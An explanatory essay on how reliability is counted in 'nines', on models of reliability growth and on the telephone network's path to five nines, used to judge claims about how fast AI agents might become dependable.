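# How quickly other engineered systems became more reliable, and what that suggests for AI agents

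## What is a nine of reliability, and what is claimed about its cost?

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job when someone uses it. Engineers who build very dependable systems count it in nines: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 99.99% is four. People have recently begun using nines in arguments about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Even occasional failures are unacceptable in many jobs, so forecasts of when agents will do those jobs depend on how hard it is to add each nine. Some engineers say every nine takes the same effort, others say each takes ten times as much as the one before, and some AI researchers expect progress to get easier. Telephone companies, airlines, nuclear plants and chip factories have decades of failure records that can be used to check these claims.

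### Counting nines

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures can occur, measured in units such as flights, hours, telephone calls, wafers or tasks. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate. Equivalently, as the applied mathematics blogger John D. Cook puts it, n nines mean a failure probability of 10⁻ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses therefore has three nines, and adding a nine always means cutting the failure rate tenfold. The number of nines can also be fractional. A reliability of 99.5% is one failure in 200, or 2.3 nines, and halving any failure rate adds 0.3 of a nine.

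For a system that should run all the time, engineers usually quote availability, the share of time in which it works.

| Reliability | Nines | Downtime per year | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 3.65 days | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 8.76 hours | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 52.6 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 5.3 minutes | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 32 seconds | 1 |

The last two columns can imply different levels of reliability for the same system, since an hour's outage at four in the morning causes fewer failed uses than an hour's outage at noon. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running online services, favors counting requests over measuring downtime. Google's services run in so many places that some part of them is nearly always up, which makes "downtime" hard to define. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims for 99.99%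 reliability can fail up to 250 of them a day and still meet its target.

The number of nines can depend heavily on the unit. In *The March of Nines*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says human drivers have about one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. Per mile, that is six nines for injuries and eight for deaths. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a 1% chance of an injury crash that year, which is only two nines per year.

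### Steps and tasks

The unit matters most for work with many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so three nines per step give one nine per task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds only 37% of the time. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time. As long as failures are rare, requiring 100 steps multiplies the failure rate by roughly 100, which lowers reliability by about two nines.

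Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, run the same arithmetic in the other direction. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. With one more nine per step (99.9%), it has the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long, about 693 steps. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore matter a good deal on a long job.

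Real models deviate from the formula. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would not fall to 50% until about turn 69. The shortfall was partly because models became more likely to err when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. The formula can also underestimate reliability, because it does not account for agents that notice and fix their mistakes.

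### Karpathy's claim

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that progress in fields such as self-driving is "a march of nines" and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He counted a demo that works 90% of the time as the first nine, with the second, third, fourth and fifth still to come. He said the Tesla team went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, but added, "I don't know what it is."

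Karpathy was explaining why he expects agents to need about a decade before one could employ them like an intern. He had taken a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the problem nearly solved. The gap between demo and product is wide, he argued, wherever failure is expensive, and he put production software in that class because one bad line can expose the personal data of millions. (Patel doubted that the lesson carries over so neatly from cars.)

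Taken literally, two or three nines in five years is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. But Karpathy was speaking from memory, and he did not say whether he was counting miles, trips, or results on some internal test. His claim is better read as a rule of thumb from someone with unusually good experience of the problem.

Many other sources repeat the same rule, but none gives a measured history to support it. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly applies it to software built on language models and credits Karpathy with coining "march of nines". Kelly, on The Technium, says the phrase has been common in high tech for many years and calls the equal-work rule "workplace folklore". Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, reports from work on high-integrity software that going from 90% to 99% is "just as hard" as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99%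 to 99.9% is as hard again.

There is at least one setting where equal cost follows from the mathematics. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model answer each step of a long puzzle several times, and accepted an answer once it led every rival by k votes. If single answers are right with probability p, and a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the vote goes wrong with probability

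1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

If each call to the model is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), requiring a lead of one vote leaves a 10% error rate, a lead of two leaves 1.2%, and a lead of three leaves 0.14%. Each extra vote of lead cuts errors about ninefold, which is nearly a whole nine, and takes about 1.25 more calls per step. The number of extra calls per nine stays flat as long as the errors are independent. In the actual run, which completed more than a million steps without a mistake, wrong answers coincided on some steps more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

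### Dearer nines and cheaper nines

Engineers who run online services tend to think that each nine costs more than the last. In *10x/9 Rule*, the reliability engineer Alex Ewerlof claims that each added nine makes a system ten times more reliable and ten times more expensive. Google warns that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, but it doesn't say that these improvements are whole nines.

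Ewerlof concedes that no firm mathematics supports the claim about cost, but he gives a plausible mechanism. At five nines, a service can be down for only 26 seconds a month. Nobody can wake an engineer, find the fault and repair it in that time, so automatic systems have to take over recovery from people. Kelly makes the broader claim that a team can't reach the next nine by doing more of what achieved the last one.

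These rules give very different totals by the fifth nine. If every nine costs one unit, five cost five units, and the last accounts for a fifth of the total. If the first costs one unit and each later nine costs ten times the one before, five cost 11,111 units, and the last accounts for nine-tenths. Kelly first describes each nine as costing as much as the one before, then, without noting the change, as costing as much as all the earlier ones combined. Under that second rule, the cost roughly doubles with each nine, and five nines cost about 16 units.

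Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Gorman says that each nine is as hard as the last, but also describes 100% reliability as a wall that pushes back harder the closer one gets. He cites a graph by the software writer Steve McConnell in which effort falls to a minimum and then climbs steeply as developers remove more of the defects before release. Gorman's two statements can both be true. If every nine takes a year, the year from 90% to 99% gains nine percentage points and the year from 99% to 99.9% gains nine-tenths of one. The total time is a straight line when plotted against the number of nines, but it rises ever more steeply when plotted against the percentage, and the percentage never reaches 100%. So the familiar remark that reliability costs rise "steeper than linear" does not by itself count against Karpathy.

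The opposite view, that progress gets easier, comes from people who forecast AI. They mostly use the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from spring 2026 by an AI safety organization, argues that beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. The argument covers software tasks whose results an agent can easily check. On these tasks the agent writes tests, runs them and fixes what fails, and once it reliably catches its own mistakes, longer tasks are not much more likely to fail. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress, was less sure. One of its two forecasters gave a 45% chance that doublings get easier, 45% that they stay equally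 hard and 10% that they get harder, while the other gave 40%, 50% and 10%. These estimates don't account for AI speeding up AI research.

However, completing longer tasks is not quite the same as gaining more nines. If steps failed independently at a constant rate, the task an agent finishes 90% of the time would be about a seventh as long as the one it finishes half the time. Redwood Research expected a much bigger gap by the end of 2026, with agents completing tasks that take humans years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. Agents may well be getting better at finishing longer tasks half the time while 90% reliability remains hard to reach.

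### Years, use and money

"The same amount of work" can mean calendar time, exposure or money. Calendar time is how long a field took to cut its failure rate. Exposure is how much the system had to be used for engineers to find and remove its faults. Money includes spending on spare equipment and salaries, and Google also counts the new features engineers would have built if they hadn't been working on reliability.

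Calendar time is the easiest of these to recover from public records, and it gives a yardstick that works across very different fields:

years per nine = years elapsed / log₁₀(old failure rate / new failure rate).

In an invented example, a company's elevators got stuck 64 times per million trips in 1980, 8 times in 1990, and once in 2000. The rate fell eightfold each decade. The base-10 logarithm of 8 is 0.903, so each decade brought about 0.9 of a nine, and a full nine took 10 / 0.903, or 11.1, years. The elevators made 200 million trips in the first decade, when the company spent $30 million on reliability, and 2 billion in the second, when it spent $90 million.

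| Decade | Failures per million trips | Years per nine | Trips per nine | Spending per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 64 to 8 | 11.1 | 221 million | $33 million |
| 1990s | 8 to 1 | 11.1 | 2.2 billion | $100 million |

This company's second nine took exactly as long as its first, but it cost three times as much and required ten times as many trips. The company therefore supports the claim that every nine takes the same effort if effort is measured in time, and the claim that each nine takes more than the last if it is measured in money or trips.

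The number of years per nine also depends on the unit used to count failures. The choice matters little when failures are rare, because switching from trips to thousands of trips multiplies the old and new failure rates by nearly the same number, so their ratio barely changes. It matters more when failures are common. If the success rate of an agent's steps improves from 90% to 99% in two years, that is two years per nine. Over tasks of 100 such steps, the failure rate drops only from almost 100% to 63%, which is a fifth of a nine, or ten years per nine. Progress in a young technology can therefore look fast or very slow depending on whether failures are counted per step or per task.

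Engineers who learn of faults only when something breaks will see a one-in-a-hundred fault about once every hundred uses and a one-in-a-million fault about once every million. Each nine would then require roughly ten times as much use as the one before, so the years per nine could stay constant only if use grew about tenfold in the time taken to add each nine.

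## What do models of reliability growth predict?

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and remove faults that appear in use. Engineers have fitted formulas to this process since the 1960s, often to plan how long to test new military equipment. The formulas describe how the failure rate falls with use rather than with years, and the most common ones imply that each additional nine of reliability takes many times more use than the one before.

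### Duane's power law

In 1964 J. T. Duane studied test records for fairly complex aircraft accessories. According to NIST, the US standards agency, he plotted the average time between failures since the start of a test against total test time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell close to a straight line, and many other engineers have since seen the same pattern.

A straight line on that kind of graph is a power law. If t is the cumulative operating time, the failure rate is

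r = at⁻ᵇ,

where a sets the level and b is how steeply the rate falls. (Duane averaged over the whole test. The current failure rate is lower than that average by a constant factor, 1 − b, so it has the same slope.) Machine learning has power laws of the same form, in which errors fall as training data grow.

Cutting r tenfold requires multiplying t by 10^(1/b), which is 100 if b is 0.5. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours would then have to reach 100,000 hours to gain a nine, and 10 million hours to gain another. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, b is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial tests, so gaining a nine can require from 46 to more than 2,000 times the previous total running time.

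The pace in calendar time again depends on how fast use grows. Suppose total use since the beginning grows by the same factor G every year. The failure rate then falls by a factor of Gᵇ every year, and

years per nine = 1 / (b log₁₀ G).

| b | Total use must grow by | Years per nine if total use doubles yearly | Years per nine if total use grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 11.1 | 81 |
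| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 46 times | 5.5 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 3.3 | 24 |

Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is therefore compatible with Duane's law, provided that "work" means years and use keeps growing exponentially. Arthur Schneiderman's rule that factory defects halve at regular intervals follows the same pattern. If use settles at a constant number of hours a year, improvement slows sharply. With b at 0.5, a product that reaches some failure rate after two years on the market would take until year 200 to gain its next nine.

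Software can improve in much the same way as Duane's aircraft parts. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyzes test records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time rose 11.7-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose only 3.65-fold. That gives a b of about 0.53, or roughly 80 times as much running time for each additional nine. The 80-fold figure is an extrapolation, because the record covers only a little over half a nine.

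The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses these formulas, lists several reasons for caution. The power law describes smooth improvement, but real systems improve in jumps when engineers install a fix. The formulas also generally assume that only the design changes between tests. If engineers debug a device in the cold and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often than before even though it has fewer faults.

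Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center doubts that reliability growth continues at all. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, he examined 14 sets of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. The failure rate rose in four of them. In the other ten it ended at an average of 17% of its initial value, a gain of about three-quarters of a nine, and in most of these the rate dropped early and then stayed flat for a long time. This evidence is thin because the initial rate can rest on a single failure. In the largest data set, one very early breakdown makes the initial failure rate look very high. But a plateau is plausible wherever engineers have removed the correctable faults and only random breakdowns remain.

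### Common faults go first

Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to differences between faults. Engineers tend to remove the worst faults early, because the faults that cause failures most often show up sooner. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing one of them improves reliability less.

The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of faults in nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Adams could estimate how often each fault caused trouble per year of running time, which few researchers can do. Derek Jones (2020) explains in a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, that IBM had usage records because it charged customers by machine use. Most other public data on software faults don't measure use, though Jones also calls Adams's data set tiny.

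Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, summarize Adams's results by sorting the faults into eight classes.

| Average running time between failures caused by one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
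| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures. The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was similar across very different products, with 5,000-year faults making up 31% to 34% of the faults in each.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of frequent faults, which engineers found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, a typical customer did better to install the fix only after the fault caused a problem, because fixes cost money to prepare and install, and some introduced new faults.

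On these figures, removing the most frequent 16% of faults would eliminate 90% of failures, which is one nine. A second nine would require removing a further half or so of all the faults. The running time needed grows even faster. If every fault were removed the first time it caused a failure anywhere, the failure rate would fall tenfold after about 140 years of combined running time and a hundredfold after about 2,400 years, which is 17 times as long, though 1,000 installations running around the clock would accumulate 2,400 years in about two and a half calendar years.

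The work needed to add a nine also depends on how engineers search for faults. Some testers try to exercise every path through a program, so they are as likely to find a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years as one that causes failures often. Others test random samples of what customers do, and tend to find the frequent faults first. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that a fix found by sampling customer use raises the average time between failures 21 times as much as a fix found by covering every path. They were promoting a development method that relies on such sampling, but the advantage follows directly from how widely faults differ in how often they cause failures.

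### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, found a limit on the failure rate that requires no knowledge of how frequent each fault is. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of f per hour. The chance that it stays hidden through t hours of use is e⁻ᶠᵗ, and engineers remove it as soon as it appears. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is therefore

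f × e⁻ᶠᵗ.

If the fault is very frequent, this is close to zero because engineers have almost certainly removed it already. If the fault is very rare, it is close to zero because f itself is tiny. The contribution is largest when f = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

N / (et).

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults. After 1,000 hours of use, its expected failure rate is at most 100 / (2.718 × 1,000), or 0.037 per hour, which is one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours the limit is 0.0037 per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. Ten times the use lowers the limit by a factor of ten, or one nine, as in Duane's law with b = 1. The estimate of the initial number of faults can be rough, because doubling it raises the limit by only 0.3 of a nine.

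The derivation assumes that engineers repair every fault after it first causes a failure, that the repairs work and add no new faults, and that people keep using the program in the same way. If new customers use it differently, faults that rarely caused failures can start causing them often. The limit also applies to an average, so an individual program can do worse by chance.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the most damaging rate for the moment in question. But it may not be far off. With faults distributed as in Adams's data, it would be about three times the true failure rate after 140 years of running and less than twice after 2,400 years. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound for programs whose fault rates form a bell curve on a logarithmic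 scale.

Duane's law and this bound cannot both hold forever. With b at 0.5, the failure rate falls more slowly than 1/t, so it would eventually exceed any limit of the form N/(et). A power law with b below 1 implies endless failures, but a fixed stock of faults runs out if each fault causes only one failure. When a system follows Duane's law for a long time, either it has so many faults that testers have barely reduced their number, or repairs and new features keep adding more. In the second case, engineers could speed up reliability growth by changing the system less often.

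### The cost of proof

Even after engineers achieve a low failure rate, they may struggle to demonstrate it. A system with a failure rate of p per trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. That chance is about 5% when p = 3/n, so n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability at that confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, 99.99% takes 30,000, and 99.999% takes 300,000.

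In practice, a system has to be more reliable than the level the team wants to demonstrate. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 (four nines) has a 74% chance. A team that wants to demonstrate three nines without relying on luck may need to build a system with nearly four.

Proving reliability through testing is impractical for the most critical equipment. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or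 about 340,000 years of running a single unit.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer with no prior opinion who sees software run for t hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. It would therefore take a billion hours without a failure to give the software an even chance of getting through the next billion. An observer who starts with strong confidence in the software needs less testing, but then most of the confidence doesn't come from the test. A developer's good record adds little. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software in all ten previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 92% chance that it will succeed in the eleventh.

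In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even if the software only just met that target, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

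Butler and Finelli then tested whether reliability growth formulas could provide a shortcut. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.077% after the sixth. In the line they fitted, each repair cuts the failure rate about fourfold, so each additional nine takes about 1.6 repairs. But each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before it. Reaching the flight target would require 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

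Running trials faster than real time can shorten testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled only one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would drop to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't speed up its trials this way.

Computers have since become much cheaper, which allows far more simulated testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this moves the limits, but they say other doubts become more important. A billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator is unrealistic or if the program that checks the answers misses the system's mistakes. They still consider some safety requirements impossible to verify before a system enters service.

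Very reliable products exist, and some contain complex software. Engineers know they are reliable mainly from operating many copies for years, so the strongest evidence for the later nines usually comes after people have begun to depend on the product.

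## How did the telephone network reach five nines?

A telephone switch connects one caller's line to another's. Until 1984 most switches in the United States belonged to the Bell System, a group of companies under AT&T. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (Kuhn, 1997) reports that AT&T expected each switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. That is three minutes a year, or 5.2 nines of availability. By the mid-1990s the average US local switch was down for about four minutes a year, close to the objective. Callers got less reliable service because a call also depends on cables, electric power and spare capacity. Outage records from the early 1990s suggest that the network as a whole had about four nines of availability.

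### Two computers in step

Bell's engineers aimed for high reliability from the start, rather than adding nines one at a time to an unreliable product. One requirement for the No. 1 ESS, Bell's first general-purpose electronic switching system, was to match the reliability of the electromechanical switches already in use (Keister, Ketchledge and Vaughan, 1964, *No. 1 ESS*). Those switches divided the work among several control units, so when one failed, the office just handled fewer calls. Matching their reliability was difficult because the No. 1 ESS put a single fast computer in charge of up to 65,000 lines, and if that computer stopped, nobody on those lines could make a call. Bell therefore installed two of every essential unit.

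The No. 1 ESS entered commercial service in 1965. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) explains how the duplicate computers worked. Both ran the same program in step, driven by one clock. In every machine cycle of 5.5 millionths of a second, special circuits compared selected signals inside the two computers, 24 bits at a time. A mismatch interrupted normal work and started a program that tested which computer was faulty. The healthy one kept handling calls while a diagnostic program located the bad circuit board and a technician replaced it.

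A mismatch between two computers does not show which one is wrong, so a faulty computer could end up running the test. Bell added a timer for this case. If the computer in charge did not reach a sound decision in time, separate circuits tried different combinations of processors, memories and the connections between them. Each combination had to run a test program built like a maze, with only one correct path, and the first to complete it took over.

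Bell also worked to speed up repairs. For an experimental electronic switch in Morris, Illinois, engineers introduced more than 50,000 faults, one at a time, and recorded the test results that each produced. They sorted the results into a dictionary. A technician with a broken switch could look up its test results and find a short list of circuit boards that might be faulty.

### What the spare computer adds

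Toy gives a formula for the average time until both computers are broken at once:

mean time to failure = μ / (2λ²),

where λ is the failure rate of one computer and μ is the repair rate, which is one divided by the average repair time. The formula follows from two steps. With two computers running, one of them fails at a rate of 2λ. The other must then survive alone until the repair is finished, and its chance of failing in that time is about λ/μ. Multiplying the two gives an outage rate of 2λ²/μ.

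If each computer in the pair fails once every 1,000 hours and a repair takes two hours, then λ is 0.001, μ is 0.5, and the pair's mean time to failure is 0.5 / 0.000002, or 250,000 hours.

| Arrangement | Average time between outages | Downtime in 40 years | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 42 days | 700 hours | 2.7 |
| Two computers | 28.5 years | 2.8 hours | 5.1 |
| Two computers, each split into six blocks | 171 years | 28 minutes | 5.9 |

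In theory, a second computer adds 2.4 nines for roughly twice the hardware. Bell's largest switches had so many components that duplicating the whole computer was not enough. Engineers therefore divided each computer into six blocks that the system could swap separately, so an outage required both copies of the same block to fail. The last row shows the effect of this change. If all six blocks are equally likely to fail, outages become one-sixth as frequent.

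Faster repair makes outages both rarer and shorter, so halving the repair time in the example would cut total downtime to a quarter. But the formula assumes that the two computers fail independently and that the system detects every fault and always switches over correctly.

### What actually stopped the switches

Those assumptions turned out to matter more than the hardware. Toy divides the downtime caused by the processors into four parts:

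| Cause | Share of downtime |
|---|---|
| Failure to detect a fault or to work around it | 35% |
| Mistakes by maintenance and office staff | 30% |
| Hardware | 20% |
| Software | 15% |

A typical mistake was to pull a circuit board out of the working computer while repairing the spare. Bell's engineers had usually blamed hardware for all downtime until they collected enough field data to see that it had other causes. Hardware caused only a fifth of the downtime, so perfect hardware would have improved availability by only 0.1 of a nine.

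The first No. 1 ESS offices had many outages. Some came from hardware and software faults that engineers could find only in real use, and others happened because maintenance staff did not yet know the machine. Engineers corrected most of the bugs in the early years, but Toy describes steady improvement over a decade. By the end of that decade, more than 1,000 of these switches served over 15 million subscribers.

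Bell published more detailed results for the No. 4 ESS, a large switch for long-distance calls that first went into service in Chicago in January 1976. E. A. Davis and P. K. Giloth (The Bell System Technical Journal, 1981) report how the switches performed in the first quarter of 1980, when about 50 were in service or soon to be.

| Measure | Result | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Time unable to process calls | 9.9 hours in 40 years (4.55 nines) | 2 hours in 40 years (5.24 nines) |
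| Calls cut off by the switch | 0.18 per 10,000 (4.74 nines) | 1.25 per 10,000 (3.90 nines) |
| Time each trunk was out of service | 38 minutes a year (4.14 nines) | 28 minutes a year (4.27 nines) |

Four years after its introduction, the No. 4 ESS switch had five times as much downtime as Bell wanted, though it cut off a seventh as many calls as Bell allowed. About one of the 9.9 hours of downtime came from planned restarts to load new software. More than 55% of the downtime fell between midnight and 8 a.m., because crews scheduled risky work for the hours when few people were calling.

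The hardware failed about as often as Bell had predicted, and component failures caused only 11% of the incidents that affected service. Software problems contributed to 25% and technicians' errors to 18%. Factors like these, which Bell's reliability model could not directly represent, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the downtime, so Bell was reconsidering its two-hour objective.

The software also kept changing. It grew from 1.16 million words of program in January 1976 to 2.16 million in February 1980, through five major new versions. After release, engineers fixed 249 problems in the first version, 352 in the second and 434 in the third. Davis and Giloth considered it neither technically nor economically feasible to find and fix every problem in so large a system.

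Service improved anyway, partly because the switches recovered faster. When both copies of certain switching equipment failed, the No. 4 ESS used to stop handling new calls for one to three minutes while it restarted. A software version introduced in 1979 could reset just the affected equipment in about two seconds. Within a year, the share of stoppages lasting less than 30 seconds rose from 2% to 34%. Engineers reduced downtime here by making the remaining faults less harmful, rather than by removing faults, as reliability growth models assume.

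### Four nines or five?

Even if every switch met its objective, a call could still fall short of five nines. Bell allowed 15 cut-offs per 10,000 long-distance calls: 1.25 for each of the four switches, 3 for each of the three links between switches, and 0.5 for each of the two local lines. The objective for the whole call was 2.8 nines. Calls could also fail before they connected. In early 1980, about 1% of the attempts that reached a No. 4 ESS ended in an error tone or a recorded announcement, mostly because of irregularities in the network feeding the switch.

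Measuring the whole network became easier after a series of large outages, including the nationwide failure of AT&T's network in 1990. Kuhn attributes that failure to interactions between systems that were synchronizing their information about one failed switch. A duplicate computer offers little protection against such a fault because it runs the same program and is likely to respond in the same way.

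Public concern about such failures led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to require outage reports. From April 6, 1992, companies had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect more than 50,000 customers, according to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), an industry group advising the FCC. The companies voluntarily lowered the threshold to 30,000 that June.

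Kuhn analyzed the reports from April 1992 to March 1994, multiplying the number of customers affected by the length of each outage.

| Cause | Outages | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders, mostly cut cables | 73 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 2,349 | 14% |
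| Hardware failures | 56 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 356 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 111 | 1% |

Kuhn puts the network's availability at "better than 99.999 percent" but does not show the calculation. The table implies a lower figure, 3.9 nines. Its outages total 17,093 million customer-minutes over two years, which is 0.0114% of the roughly 150 trillion line-minutes of possible service. The 150 trillion assumes about 142 million lines, the number that the seven regional Bell companies, GTE and Sprint together had in 1995 according to an FCC report, *Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies* (Kraushaar 1998).

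| Failures included | Minutes lost per line per year | Availability | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported outages | 60 | 99.989% | 3.9 |
| All except overloads | 34 | 99.994% | 4.2 |
| Company staff errors, hardware and software | 14 | 99.997% | 4.6 |
| Hardware and software only | 5.5 | 99.999% | 5.0 |

The number of lines is approximate because it comes from a slightly later year and leaves out small companies. But with all outages counted, the network would have reached five nines only if the country had had 1.6 billion lines, which is more than any plausible correction would give. The network reached five nines only if we count equipment failures and exclude outages caused by storms, cut cables, overloads and mistakes.

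Companies reported every customer served by an overloaded facility, even though an overloaded switch does not drop calls in progress and still accepts some new ones. The reports therefore overstate the effect of overloads, and the true figure for all causes probably lies between 3.9 and 4.2 nines, at least for outages large enough to report.

The reporting threshold has the opposite effect, because it excludes small outages. In Kraushaar's figures for 1995, the average unscheduled switch outage of more than two minutes affected between 5,000 and 27,000 lines, depending on the company, so a typical one would not have appeared in Kuhn's table. These small outages added little downtime in total, since unscheduled switch outages of every size put each line out of service for about 2.6 minutes in 1995, averaged over all nine companies.

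Faults on individual lines are a bigger omission. In 1995, the companies confirmed 113 to 220 troubles per 1,000 lines. Kraushaar does not say how long home and business customers waited for repairs, but if every trouble cut off service for a day, the average line would have lost 2.7 to 5.3 hours that year. That alone would limit availability to 3.2 to 3.5 nines. Some troubles surely didn't cut off service completely, so this is a rough upper estimate of the downtime.

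However, it is in line with the companies' goal. Bellcore, the regional Bell companies' shared research organization, set an availability objective of 99.93% for local networks, which allows about six hours of downtime a year, or 120 times as much as the objective for a switch. Kuhn explains the difference by cost. Companies could have prevented most overloads by building more capacity, but they had learned over decades what balance of price and reliability their customers would accept. A higher standard for switches than for lines also makes sense because a broken switch cuts off thousands of people, while a broken line usually cuts off one household.

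Enriquez, Brown and Patterson, in *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, repeated Kuhn's analysis with 179 outages from 2000. Overloads caused only about 1% of customer-minutes that year, which suggests that the 44% in Kuhn's data came from a few unusually long events. They also counted blocked calls, which people tried to make but could not. Like the count of failed requests that Google prefers, this measure excludes outages that nobody noticed. Human error caused 64% of the blocked calls, with company staff and contractors responsible for 40% and outsiders for 24%.

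Software caused little of the downtime in either study, even though a switch runs on millions of lines of code. Kuhn gives several reasons. Designers devoted about half of that code to detecting and correcting errors. Switches could also route calls around a failed part of the network, and operators watched them day and night, often fixing a software failure by restarting the switch. Telephone networks can tolerate a restart because a brief interruption rarely does lasting harm. Kuhn contrasts them with flight-control software, where a failure of a few seconds can destroy the aircraft.

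### How long it took, and what it cost

By the mid-1990s, ordinary switches had roughly reached the old Bell objective. Average downtime, including scheduled stoppages, was 4.4 minutes per switch in 1995, 4.5 in 1996 and 3.8 in 1997, based on Kraushaar's company figures weighted by number of switches. Downtime varied widely between companies. In 1995, it was about 39 seconds per switch at both Pacific Telesis and Bell Atlantic, and nearly eight minutes at US West.

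The No. 4 ESS was down for 14.9 minutes a year in early 1980. A drop from that to 4.4 minutes in 1995 is a gain of 0.53 of a nine in 15 years, or about 28 years per nine. This estimate is rough because it compares large long-distance switches with mostly smaller local ones, and the companies may not have counted downtime the same way. It also leaves out the first years after each new switch appeared, when engineers were removing the most obvious faults and progress was probably faster.

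The money spent on reliability is harder to trace. The Bell Laboratories Record (1965) describes the first commercial No. 1 ESS, in Succasunna, New Jersey, as the result of 20 years of organized effort. Keister and colleagues call it the largest development project that Bell Laboratories had undertaken for the Bell System. But any electronic switch would have needed most of this effort, which also went toward new services and cheaper manufacturing.

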